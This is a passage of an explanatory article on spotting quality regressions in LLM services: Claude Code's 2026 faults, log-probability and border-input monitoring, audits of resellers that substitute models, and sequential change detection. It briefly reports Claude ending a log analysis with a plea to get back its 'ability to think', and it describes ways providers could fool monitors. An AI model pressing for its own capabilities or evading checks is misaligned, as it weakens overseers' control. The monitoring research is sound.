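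The lower effort setting and the reasoning bug overlapped in time, the length instruction came after Anthropic had fixed both, and each change reached different people:

| Dates in 2026 | Changes in force | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Lower effort | Anyone on the default setting |
| 26 March–6 April | Lower effort, lost reasoning | The same people, and anyone who resumed an idle session |
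| 7–9 April | Lost reasoning | Anyone who resumed an idle session |
| 10–15 April | None of the three | People who had not installed the fix |
| 16–20 April | Length instruction | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

A programmer who always chose high effort and never left a session idle would have noticed nothing until 16 April. A colleague who used the default effort setting and returned to an open session after lunch would have had trouble from 4 March, and more from 26 March. The colleague's sessions would still have gone wrong after Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April, which could easily have suggested that effort had never been the cause. Both may have switched to a new model on 16 April, the day the length instruction arrived, so comparing that week with the one before would have mixed the effects of the two changes.

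Averaged over all users, these experiences looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation, and its own evaluations did not reproduce them. Separate scores for each effort setting, idle time and program version would have been more likely to reveal the problems, for the same reason that the retailer needs separate pass rates for easy and hard questions. But nobody knew beforehand that idle time mattered.

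### An outside analysis of the logs

In early April, before Anthropic's report, Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD, complained on GitHub that Claude Code could no longer handle complex engineering. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* quotes her as writing that every senior engineer on her team had had similar experiences. Her complaint came with an analysis of 6,852 session logs containing 234,760 tool calls. A blog post, *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), credits the data analysis to Ben Vanik, whose GitHub account, benvanik, hosts the text as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026).

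The analysis measured the tool's behavior rather than the quality of its answers. The model read 6.6 files per edit between 30 January and 12 February, but 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. Users interrupted it 0.9 times per 1,000 tool calls in the early period and 11.4 times in late March. These measures are useful because a program can count them in every session without a grader.

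The evidence for a particular cause is much weaker. benvanik linked the decline to a change in early March that hid the model's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team (bcherny on the forum Hacker News) replied that this change affected only the display. He said that hidden reasoning had probably distorted the analysis, and pointed to two other changes. Opus 4.6 had decided for itself how long to think since its launch on 9 February, and the default effort had fallen to medium in early March.

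The weekly figures fit the February change better than any of the three in Anthropic's report. The ratio of reads to edits was 6.3 in the week of 2 February, 5.2 a week later and 2.8 in the week of 16 February, then stayed between 1.6 and 3.2. Most of the fall therefore happened before 4 March. The "good" period also spans the Opus 4.6 launch, so some of its sessions may have used an older model.

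The logs have other problems as comparison data:

- They come from one group's work on four software projects, with 50 or more sessions running at once at the busiest times.
- The January logs, which covered much of the earlier work, no longer exist. The percentages imply about 1,160 edits in the good period and almost 15,000 in the bad one.
- The work changed. In February, one to three sessions ran at a time. In early March, the number rose to between five and ten or more, across ten projects.
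- A script that caught the model giving up early or asking needless permission fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. But its author wrote it in response to such incidents, so it may not have been running earlier.
- Claude itself produced the analysis, and the text ends with a plea from the model to get back its "ability to think".

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* notes that the symptoms match the causes Anthropic found, though Anthropic's report does not confirm every claim. The logs are good evidence that the tool behaved differently on these projects, but they can't separate the effect of Anthropic's changes from that of a larger and more varied workload.

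### What broader tests and staged releases can catch

In a staged release, a company gives a change to a small share of users and compares them with everyone else over the same days. If it picks the users at random, anything that affects both groups alike cancels out, such as a run of hard questions or a general rise in expectations. For any change that might make Claude Code less capable, Anthropic has promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods" in which only a limited group has the change.

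A staged release would not have caught all of these faults. OpenAI's A/B test was a staged release, and it failed because it measured approval. To catch the bug that deleted reasoning, a trial needed time and a variety of users more than it needed a large group, because it had to include people who left a session for an hour and came back.

A fault that affects few requests takes a very large trial to detect when all requests are pooled. With a pass rate of 82% again and the usual 5% significance level, the retailer needs about 2,700 conversations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall of three points. The fall of 0.16 points from the routing example requires about 900,000. If the provider records which server handled each request, it can compare the misrouted requests with the others directly. The assumed difference is then 20 points, and about 75 conversations of each kind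 are enough. Only the provider can make this comparison, because customers can't see which server answered them.

More kinds of tests would have helped OpenAI, which had none for sycophancy, and a broader suite did help Anthropic with the length instruction. But each extra test can raise a false alarm. If a team runs 40 tests on a harmless change and flags any result that chance would produce one time in 20, it will flag two on average. It then has to repeat the flagged tests on new questions before blocking a release.

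A team also has to test the final combination of changes, as well as each change separately. OpenAI's candidate changes each looked beneficial but caused harm when combined, and Anthropic says that the length instruction hurt coding when combined with other prompt changes. Removing one change at a time, as Anthropic did with parts of its system prompt, can show which one is responsible.

The tests also have to run on the product customers use. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. After the 2026 faults, it said more of its staff would use the public build of Claude Code, because many had been using a version for testing new features.

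### Complaints as an alarm

Users exposed real faults in all three incidents, sometimes weeks before the provider understood them. Willison concluded in April 2026 that the complaints about Claude Code had been justified, although the models themselves were not the cause. A company might reasonably count complaints and raise an alarm when the number rises.

Complaints can also rise when the product stays the same. On Chatbot Arena, rejections of unchanged models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Chen and colleagues describe voters there as choosing "both are bad" when they judge both answers to be below the lowest quality they will accept, and otherwise picking the better answer or calling a tie.

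Suppose the two answers score 5.5 and 4. With a threshold of 5, the first answer wins. If the threshold rises to 6, the voter rejects both, even though the first is still better. A higher threshold can therefore increase complaints without changing the ranking of models. A voter who looks more closely and notices more flaws would produce the same pattern, so the votes alone can't show which happened.

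When Chen and colleagues compared votes from the same network address over time, the rate of rejection rose by 1.90 points a month, so turnover among voters does not fully explain the change. Newcomers became harsher too, with a first recorded vote on a given pair 11.6 points more likely to be "both are bad" in August 2024 than in May 2023. Voters were not harsher in the comparison immediately after seeing a strong model, which suggests that standards rose through long experience rather than brief contrast.

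An alarm based on these votes would have gone off for 17 of the 18 unchanged models that had enough votes for a separate test, because each of the 17 showed a statistically significant rise in rejections. A company watching only its own model would have concluded that the model was getting worse. Meanwhile, the models on the site had improved so much that a typical one from August 2024 would have been expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet the share of all votes in which visitors rejected both answers went from 19.4% at the start of the period to 20.6% at the end.

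Chen and colleagues also used the other models to correct for this. For each model, they estimated the monthly change in rejections from only the pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that change from the model's own figures. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Three of the 18 models still showed a significant rise, and one a significant fall. If rejections of the retailer's assistant went up by four points while rejections of an unchanged assistant went up by three, only one point would need explaining. However, the same people have to judge both assistants over the same period, and few companies keep an old assistant running for comparison.

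The speed of a change helps separate the two causes. Standards on Chatbot Arena rose by less than half a point a week on average, far too slowly to explain why GPT-4o seemed so much worse within a weekend, or why reports about Claude jumped on 29 August 2025. The gradual build-up of complaints about Claude Code in March 2026 is harder to interpret by speed alone, because the Chatbot Arena votes end in August 2024 and nobody knows how fast programmers' standards were rising by 2026.

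A sudden jump isn't proof either. On 7 August 2024, rejections of unchanged pairs on Chatbot Arena jumped by an estimated 8.7 points as daily traffic rose from about 5,800 comparisons to 7,500. A popular new model had just appeared on the site and may have attracted different visitors. News coverage of a supposed decline could presumably have a similar effect on a company's complaint figures.

The content of complaints is more informative than their number. A Thai word in an English answer is a fault whatever the user's standards. After Anthropic found the disappearing-token fault in Haiku 3.5, it recognised matching symptoms in reports about Opus 3 and rolled back the change there too. In 2026, Anthropic credited the repairs to users who had sent feedback through the program or posted specific examples its engineers could reproduce. Complaints also depend on someone watching the output.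 A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a programmer notices a drop in quality during a conversation, whereas an automated pipeline may run three more tasks before anyone sees the damage.

These incidents make complaints look more reliable than they probably are, because companies rarely publish a long report after finding nothing wrong. A partial exception is *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), which describes an inquiry into complaints that Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, had got worse. The Codex team found no single large fault, only smaller ones and changes in behaviour that new features had encouraged.

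Even that finding may have been incomplete. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the developer johnzfitch says that in January 2026 he traced another fault to a security step that ran whenever the program started. By his account, it had been in public releases since 1 October 2025, a month before OpenAI published its findings. He is the only source for this, and his account doesn't show that the fault caused the complaints.

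## Hourly monitoring of 189 model endpoints from outside

Unlike the provider, a customer can't inspect the servers or release history and sees only the replies, which have been expensive to test frequently. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions DailyBench, a project that put benchmark questions to five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. The paper's own test is far cheaper, and it ran every hour for more than four months on 189 endpoints. An endpoint here is one model as served by one provider, so the same model at two providers counts as two.

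### One letter in, one token out

The test sends the single letter "x" and asks for a one-token reply. It records the probabilities of possible tokens, and which one the model returns doesn't matter. Some providers report these probabilities for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. They give them as natural logarithms, so 50% becomes −0.69 and 1% becomes −4.6. On this scale, a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% is as large as a rise from 30% to 60%.

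Log probabilities contain much more information than the reply. Suppose an update raises one token's probability from 50% to 52%. If you see only which token the model picked, you need about 9,800 replies from before the update and 9,800 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. The log probability moves from −0.69 to −0.65, and you can detect this from a handful of replies if the log probability is otherwise fairly steady.

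The prompt "x" can reveal an update that has nothing to do with the letter x because training usually adjusts all of a model's weights, so an update aimed at one subject also affects the model's output on others. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, gave a small open model extra training on computer code and could then detect a difference in how it continued paragraphs from Wikipedia. Chauvin and colleagues also tried prompts of up to 33 tokens, which detected changes only slightly better than "x".

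### Why identical requests give different numbers

When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent the prompt "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for two weeks, each token's log probability fluctuated around an average. The temperature setting can't explain this, because it affects how the software draws a token, and the log probabilities come from an earlier step.

The cause is mostly rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. If a computer that rounds to whole numbers adds 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right, it gets 1,000 after each step. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, rounds that to 1 and ends with 1,001.

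A language model performs a huge number of additions for each token. The server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how it splits up the sums. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that a user who repeats a prompt can therefore get a different output because other people's traffic has changed. Willison (2025) quotes an article that calls this varying load the primary reason outputs fluctuate. Successive requests may also go to different chips.

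The monitor therefore has to test whether the averages have moved by more than the usual fluctuations explain. An alarm that went off whenever two readings differed would go off constantly.

### A comparison of two days

Suppose the retailer sends "x" to its assistant's model three times on Monday and three times on Tuesday, and the provider reports only the two likeliest tokens. On Monday they are "Hello" and "Hi", and on Tuesday they are "It" and "Hello". The averages (invented for this example) are:

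| Token | Monday | Tuesday | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hello | −0.6 | −1.5 | 0.9 |
| Hi | −1.2 | −1.5 (filled in) | 0.3 |
| It | −1.2 (filled in) | −0.6 | 0.6 |

When a token is missing from a response's list of log probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues assign it the lowest value on the list. Its true value can't be higher, or the token would have been listed. This substitution usually makes a change look smaller than it is.

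The test statistic is the average of the differences, here (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.6. For *n* tokens with averages *a* before and *b* after, the formula is S = (1/*n*) × Σ|*a* − *b*|.

A permutation test then estimates how often chance would produce a difference at least this large. It pools the six responses, splits them at random into two groups of three, recalculates the statistic, and repeats this many times. If the model hasn't changed, Monday's and Tuesday's responses are interchangeable, so the real grouping should look like any other. The p-value is the share of groupings whose statistic is at least as large as the real grouping's.

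Six responses can form two labelled groups of three in 20 ways. If the numbers barely vary within a day, only the real grouping and its mirror image give a difference of 0.6. The other 18 mix the two days and give about 0.2. The p-value is therefore 2/20 = 0.1, above the usual 5% threshold even though the two days look completely different. Three responses a day are too few, so Chauvin and colleagues' use of ten on each side matters: it allows 184,756 groupings, and a difference this clear would get a p-value close to zero.

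The permutation test does not require the fluctuations to follow a particular distribution, but it assumes that the responses would be interchangeable if nothing had changed. Comparing ten responses from a quiet night with ten from a busy afternoon could break that assumption, because the load differs.

### A benchmark of small changes

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to measure how small a change the test can detect. They took five open models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters and made 58 variants of each, 290 in all. They trained some variants further on between 1 and 512 example conversations. For others, they deleted a share of the weights or added random noise to them. They imitated other users' traffic by mixing their prompts with random conversations in the same batch.

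They compared log-probability tracking with two tests that use ordinary replies. One uses 100 multiple-choice algebra questions from MMLU, a knowledge test, and checks whether the model's accuracy on each question has changed.

The other is Gao and colleagues' Model Equality Testing, which collects several continuations of each of 25 prompts before and after a possible change. Its kernel, the rule for scoring how alike two texts are, counts the positions where both have the same token. "The cat sat down" and "The dog sat down" match at three positions. The test checks whether texts from the same period resemble each other more than texts from different periods. If pairs from the same period match at 20 positions on average and pairs from different periods at 14, the distance between the periods is 20 + 20 − 2 × 14 = 12. Without a change, the distance would be close to zero. A permutation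 test can supply the p-value here too.

Chauvin and colleagues summarise each method's accuracy as an AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that a test run on an altered model gives a higher reading than one run on the original, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column of the table is calculated from the published costs:

| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Yearly cost, one round of prompts an hour | Yearly cost, one full test an hour |
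|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 | about $2.80 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 | about $6,600 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 | about $2,900 |

The annual cost of $0.14 covers one request an hour at GPT-4.1 prices. A full test compares ten responses with ten others, so running a new one every hour would take 20 requests an hour and cost about $2.80 a year. All three methods are priced this way, so log-probability tracking is still about 1,000 times cheaper than Model Equality Testing. The main drawback of sending one request an hour is the detection delay, because ten new responses take ten hours to collect. A retailer that wants to detect changes sooner can easily afford the extra few dollars.

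The first two AUC intervals overlap a lot, so it's unclear from the benchmark whether log probabilities detect changes better than the algebra questions overall. Log probabilities have a clearer advantage on very small changes. In the experiments that deleted weights, log-probability tracking reached an AUC of 0.9 with about 0.1% of the weights deleted. To reach the same AUC, the algebra questions needed about 6% deleted and Model Equality Testing needed half. All three methods were poor at detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. On one model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

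Model Equality Testing does better on the larger changes that Gao and colleagues designed it to detect. They tested it on quantised models, whose weights are stored less precisely to save money, and on watermarked models, whose word choices carry a hidden statistical mark. With ten samples per prompt, its median chance of detecting the difference was 77.4%.

TinyChange may also slightly overstate how well log-probability tracking works. Its models are much smaller than most commercial ones, and its simulated traffic reproduces the effect of batching but not the effect of sending requests to different kinds of hardware.

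### Thirty-seven suspected changes

In the field study, Chauvin and colleagues had no record of when the models had changed, so they couldn't check whether their alarms were correct. They replaced the permutation test with a strict rule. Every hour, they compared two adjacent windows of 24 responses from each endpoint. They counted a change only if the statistic was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

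A statistic of 1.0 means that a typical token became about 2.7 times more or less likely. The Monday and Tuesday example scores only 0.6, so the rule would not have flagged it, even though the most likely token changed. The field study therefore could not detect most of the tiny alterations in the benchmark, but it probably had few false alarms from ordinary fluctuations. Each window also covers a full day, which evens out differences between busy and quiet hours.

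The rule found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at seven of the ten providers:

| Provider | Endpoints | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 18 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 36 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 71 | 11 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 14 | 1 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 0 | 0 |
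| DeepSeek | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and host. A published weights file doesn't change by itself, so the provider must have altered how it served the model or replaced the model with another. Chauvin and colleagues point out that users might expect open-weight models to be especially stable.

The imbalance arises partly because most of the endpoints served open-weight models. If every endpoint at OpenAI, xAI and Azure served a closed model, which fits the counts, about 80% of the sample served open-weight models. Those endpoints would then have changed about 1.1 times a year each, compared with 0.3 for endpoints serving closed models, though the lower rate is based on only three changes.

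No provider confirmed any of these changes. In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked some providers about the changes noticed by then. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The shifts are large enough that something probably changed at most of these endpoints, but nobody outside the companies knows what. The 37 are not all independent, because two of them appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model.

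OpenAI's models may have changed despite the zero, because a modest update could have moved the log probabilities by less than the rule required.

### Changes that one token can't reveal

Most endpoints don't offer log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues sent requests to all 813 endpoints listed on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many providers. Of the 710 that answered, 164 (23%) returned log probabilities.

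Providers can also withdraw the option or make it expensive. Within a single hour on 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. A dishonest provider could also recognise the lone "x" prompt and answer it with the old model. Chauvin and colleagues think this would be risky, because other prompts could expose the inconsistency and being caught would damage the provider more than an undisclosed update would.

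Some changes don't affect the first token. For example, a provider could shorten answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop. Rare faults are also easy to miss. Anthropic's routing fault initially affected 0.8% of requests, so a monitor sending 24 requests a day would have encountered it about once every five days, and the daily average would have hidden it. Tests that call the API directly also miss changes to the harness, as in the Claude Code case.

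### Prompts on which the model is undecided

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that works without log probabilities. It sets the temperature to 0, so the model should always choose the most likely token. For most prompts, one token is well ahead, and a small update has no visible effect. But if two tokens are almost tied, rounding differences between requests decide which one the model chooses, and the same prompt gets different replies. The paper calls such a prompt a border input. Even a tiny change to the weights can put one token clearly ahead, and the other then stops appearing.

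The researchers also showed mathematically that, as the temperature approaches 0, a small change becomes undetectable on a prompt where one token is clearly the most likely. But on a prompt where the top tokens are exactly tied, the signal grows without limit relative to the noise.

The method has three steps:

1. Send many very short prompts three times each and keep those that get more than one reply.
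2. Send five of these prompts 50 times each to get a baseline.
3. For each later test, send the five prompts three times each and compare the replies with the baseline.

Suppose one prompt got "Yes" 25 times and "No" 25 times in the baseline, and now gets "Yes" three times out of three. The share of "Yes" has gone from 50% to 100%, a distance of 0.5. This is weak evidence by itself, because an unchanged model would give three identical replies a quarter of the time. But if all five prompts were evenly split in the baseline, an unchanged model would give three identical replies to each of them only about once in 1,000 tests.

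On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. The next-best method that uses only replies, Model Equality Testing at temperature 0, reached 0.61 at that price and 0.88 for $67. The $2.20 appears to cover all 15 requests every hour, so it should be compared with the $2.80 for a full log-probability test, not the $0.14.

Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on 78% of the 131 inexpensive endpoints they searched. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. They counted a change as lasting if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days.

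Together AI's public changelog confirms one of the eight changes. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. The researchers suspect that two other changes, at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, were also swaps, because Together had redirected the same DeepSeek model to a newer version that month. This is a guess, since it relies on a different company's changelog.

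Border inputs have their own drawbacks. The monitor has to find new ones after an update breaks the ties. Two endpoints hid the model's reasoning, so the researchers couldn't see the first token it wrote. Some models, including Anthropic's newer ones, don't accept a temperature of 0. At higher temperatures, the model picks different tokens at random even without a tie, so more prompts look like border inputs, but they are less sensitive to a change.

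### Auditing a reseller

Many customers buy access through a relay, a company that resells other companies' models through a single interface. A relay can charge for an expensive model and answer with a cheap one. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) detects this with simple multiple-choice requests, such as picking a random number, letter or colour. This works because language models are bad at choosing randomly, and each model picks certain options more often than others, in its own pattern.

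The researchers first send five such requests to a trusted source, usually the model's official provider, 1,000 times each, and can reuse the results in later audits. Each audit sends the relay the same five requests 50 times each, 250 in all. For every request, a chi-squared test compares the observed counts with those expected if the relay and the trusted source had the same preferences. Suppose the official model picks 7 in 400 of 1,000 replies and the relay picks it in 5 of 50. If their preferences were the same, the relay would be expected to pick 7 about 19 times. The p-value is about 0.00002.

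The audit then combines the p-values from the five requests. Miao and colleagues convert each one to tan(π(0.5 − p)), which is 0 for a p-value of 0.5 and very large for a tiny one, then average the results and convert the average back to a p-value. With a simple average of the p-values, four uninformative requests would hide one revealing one. With this method, if one request gives 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.005, still strong evidence of a difference.

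They tested 16 models, substituting each one for each of the others, for a total of 240 pairs. The average p-value for most pairs was between 0.001 and 0.0001. Even the hardest pair, in which Tencent's hy3 was substituted for glm-5.3, averaged about 0.005. For the four models they studied more closely, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time. This figure is weak evidence about false alarms, however, because only one of the 16 comparisons behind it involves the genuine model. It would still be 99.5% if the test caught every substitution but wrongly flagged an honest relay 8% of the time.

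Auditing one of those four models costs between $0.003 and $0.048, so auditing it daily would cost about $1 to $18 a year.

The method can also estimate what share of its traffic a relay diverts to another model. In simulations with an even split between two models, the estimate was typically off by about six percentage points with 50 replies per request, and by less than two points with 500. These simulations assume that the relay diverts requests at random, but a relay that recognised the audit questions could send only those to the genuine model.

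The stored results can also go out of date. If the official provider updates the model, a relay that faithfully passes on the new version may fail the audit. The retailer could use the same audit to test for drift by comparing the official endpoint's current results with its older ones.

### From a detected change to a harmful one

All these tests can detect differences that may not matter to anyone. On one Chutes endpoint in the 2025 field study, the text of the most likely tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues think the cause was probably a superficial change in the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens. Their method matches tokens by their text, so it would have treated the old tokens as missing and their replacements as new.

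Harmless configuration changes can also trigger the relay test. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same and changed its configuration in up to 26 ways, such as adding a neutral system prompt or adjusting the temperature. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of the audits after each minor change. DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1% after moderate changes, such as an instruction to answer directly. A relay that adds a sentence to the system prompt could therefore look like one that has swapped the model.

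In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models and flagged 11 as different from the published weights. Some of the differences were as large as those between separate models. On a set of programming problems, however, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracies. Some pairs were far apart yet about equally accurate, often because both were bad at the task in different ways. For example, one version of Llama wrote plausible but incorrect code, while another wrote nonsense. Liang, one of Gao's colleagues on the paper, is a co-founder of Together AI, which was among the nine providers audited. Together AI's endpoints all passed. The paper discloses his role and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

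One response is to raise the alarm threshold until ordinary differences between honest providers no longer trigger it. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from TokenRhythm Technologies, shows that this can let model substitution go undetected. With a threshold that tolerated a range of legitimate settings, an adapted version of Model Equality Testing never detected when a provider answered 10% of 200 requests with another model. The paper's own method uses a local copy of the claimed model to score how surprising each reply is. It then adjusts for any shift that affects all the replies and counts the ones that still stand out.

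This method kept false alarms at or below 6.9% on 26 endpoints that served the model they advertised. With 200 requests, it caught a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one of the other three, where an older Qwen model from the developer's own platform was substituted for a newer one, it caught none. The method needs the model's weights, so only the developer can use it on a closed model. The company designed the comparison in which its method did best, so an independent repeat would be useful.

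Chauvin and colleagues argue that providers should disclose anything that systematically affects outputs, because even a change that leaves quality intact can stop a researcher from reproducing a result. That is a good argument for disclosure, but a retailer's on-call team still needs to know whether customers are getting worse answers.

For that team, an outside monitor is most useful as a cheap trigger for more expensive tests, as Chauvin and colleagues suggest. When the log probabilities jump, the retailer can rerun its fixed test set without waiting for the nightly run. If the pass rate holds, the retailer can record the date of the jump and set a new baseline for the monitor.

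The retailer can also send an "x" to its grader. If the pass rate falls on the day the grader's log probabilities jump, while the assistant's stay level, the team should check the grader first. If both stay level, either model could still have changed, because a change can be too small to trigger the alarm or appear only after the first token.

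## Watching a stream continuously without constant false alarms

Every monitor described so far repeatedly compares new results with old ones, and each comparison can raise a false alarm. Suppose the retailer runs a significance test every night at the usual 5% level. If nothing has changed, each test has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. Over 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Over a year, at least one is practically certain, and the on-call team should expect about 18.

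If the retailer planned exactly 20 tests, it could run each at 0.25% and keep the total risk at or below 5%. Statisticians call this the Bonferroni correction. But a monitor has no planned end, and if it keeps testing at any fixed level, a false alarm eventually becomes almost certain.

Some common drift detectors have no significance level at all. The population stability index sorts the values of a measure into bins and compares the share in each bin with the baseline, and teams often raise an alarm when the index exceeds 0.2. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran it for 30 simulated days on census records drawn from an unchanging pool. With 50 records a day it raised an alarm on all 30 days, with 100 on 29, and with 200 on fewer than two. Fifty records in ten bins make five per bin on average, but chance often makes it three or seven, and the index counts that as drift.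 The retailer gets about 21 conversations an hour, so an hourly index would go off constantly. (Singh also reports that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms from three other detectors, but the published counts are the same with and without it.)

In *When Your Model Stops Working*, Farran (2026) tested seven detectors from a popular software library on 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 items before anything changed. At their default settings, four of the seven raised a false alarm on more than 90% of the streams. Another, ADWIN, raised one on fewer than 1% and still caught an abrupt change after 27 items on average, so a detector can react quickly without such frequent false alarms. Li found that a rolling test on a grader's scores also raised false alarms on most unchanged streams, 75% in one dataset and 67% in another.

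### Two kinds of guarantee

A lifetime bound limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, for example to 5%, however long the monitor runs. The other usual guarantee sets a minimum average run length, the average number of items before a false alarm on an unchanged system. The retailer handles 182,500 conversations a year, so it might ask for an average run length of at least 182,500.

If the average time to a false alarm is one year and a false alarm is equally likely at every conversation, there is a 63% chance of one within the first year and an 8% chance within the first month. The lifetime bound is much stricter, but *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) points out that, under this bound, changes take longer to detect when the system has been stable for longer beforehand.

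### Cumulative sums

The classic method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the retailer accepts a failure rate of 10% and wants to know if it rises to 30%. A failure is three times as likely at the higher rate, so each failure multiplies the evidence by 3. A pass is less likely (70% against 90%), so each pass multiplies it by 7/9. If *L* is the multiplier for the latest item, the recursion is

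new evidence = *L* × max(old evidence, 1).

Starting from 1, two failures, a pass and another failure take the value to 3, 9, 7 and then 21. Taking logarithms turns the multiplications into additions, which is where the name comes from.

The "max" makes CUSUM start each item from at least 1, so evidence against a change doesn't accumulate while the system is healthy. Without it, the product of the multipliers would be about 0.000009 after 100 conversations with ten failures, and a real decline would first have to raise it back to 1.

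If you know the failure rates before and after the change, no other method with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case average delay. But the retailer doesn't know how bad the next decline will be. Setting the alarm threshold is also hard because it usually requires a realistic simulation or a long record of the unchanged system.

### Betting that something has changed

A newer approach treats monitoring as gambling. Start with $1 and bet on each conversation that the assistant will fail more often than it should. Let *x* be 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and multiply the money each time by

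1 + *b*(*x* − 0.10),

where *b* is the size of the bet. With *b* = 2, a failure multiplies the money by 2.8 and a pass by 0.8. If the true failure rate is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the game is fair. If the rate is lower, the gambler loses on average. Either way, no rule for when to stop can bring the expected winnings above the original $1. The amount of money over time is an example of an e-process, and it measures the evidence that the failure rate has gone above 10%.

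The alarm sounds when the money reaches $20. If many gamblers bet this way on an unchanged system and each stopped on reaching $20, they would average at most $1 each, so at most one in 20 could reach $20. More generally, by Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α on an unchanged system is at most α. A threshold of $20 therefore keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 5%, however often anyone looks. The bound holds even if the conversations differ, as long as the chance of a failure, given everything that came before, never exceeds 10%.

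How fast the money grows after a decline depends on the bet. At a true failure rate of 30% with *b* = 2, the logarithm of the money rises on average by 0.3 × ln 2.8 + 0.7 × ln 0.8 = 0.153 per item. Reaching 20 requires a rise of ln 20 = 3.0, which takes 3.0 / 0.153 ≈ 20 items.

| Bet | Failure | Pass | Items needed at a 30% failure rate | Items needed at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b* = 2 | × 2.8 | × 0.8 | about 20 | the money tends to shrink |
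| *b* = 0.5 | × 1.45 | × 0.95 | about 40 | about 250 |

These figures assume that the betting starts when the decline does, and they ignore random variation. A formula from Shin and colleagues that accounts for it gives an average delay of at most about 35 items for *b* = 2 at 30%, and at most about 400 for *b* = 0.5 at 15%.

The large bet fails when the failure rate is 15% because the money in a typical run shrinks by about 3.5% per item, so the alarm may never sound. The average amount of money still grows by 10% per item, but only because a few very lucky runs win enormous sums. With *b* = 2, the money in a typical run shrinks at any failure rate below about 18%.

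### Adaptive bets and restarts

Since the retailer doesn't know how large a decline will be, it can split the dollar and put 50 cents on each bet. The alarm still sounds when the total reaches $20, so one half must grow by a factor of 40, rather than the 20 a full dollar would need. That takes about 24 items at a 30% failure rate and 305 at 15%, a small increase over putting the full dollar on the right bet. Shin and colleagues warn against running many bets with a full dollar each and using whichever is ahead, because that generally breaks the guarantee.

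The retailer can also change the bet over time. If recent failures suggest a rate of 15%, it can move to a smaller *b*. The game stays fair as long as the retailer sets each bet before seeing the result.

Restarts deal with the unknown date of the change. On an unchanged system with *b* = 2, the money typically falls to about $0.00006 within 100 items. If the failure rate then rises to 30%, winning back that loss takes another 64 items or so. The Shiryaev–Roberts method avoids this by staking a new dollar on every item and adding up all the money:

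new total = *L* × (old total + 1).

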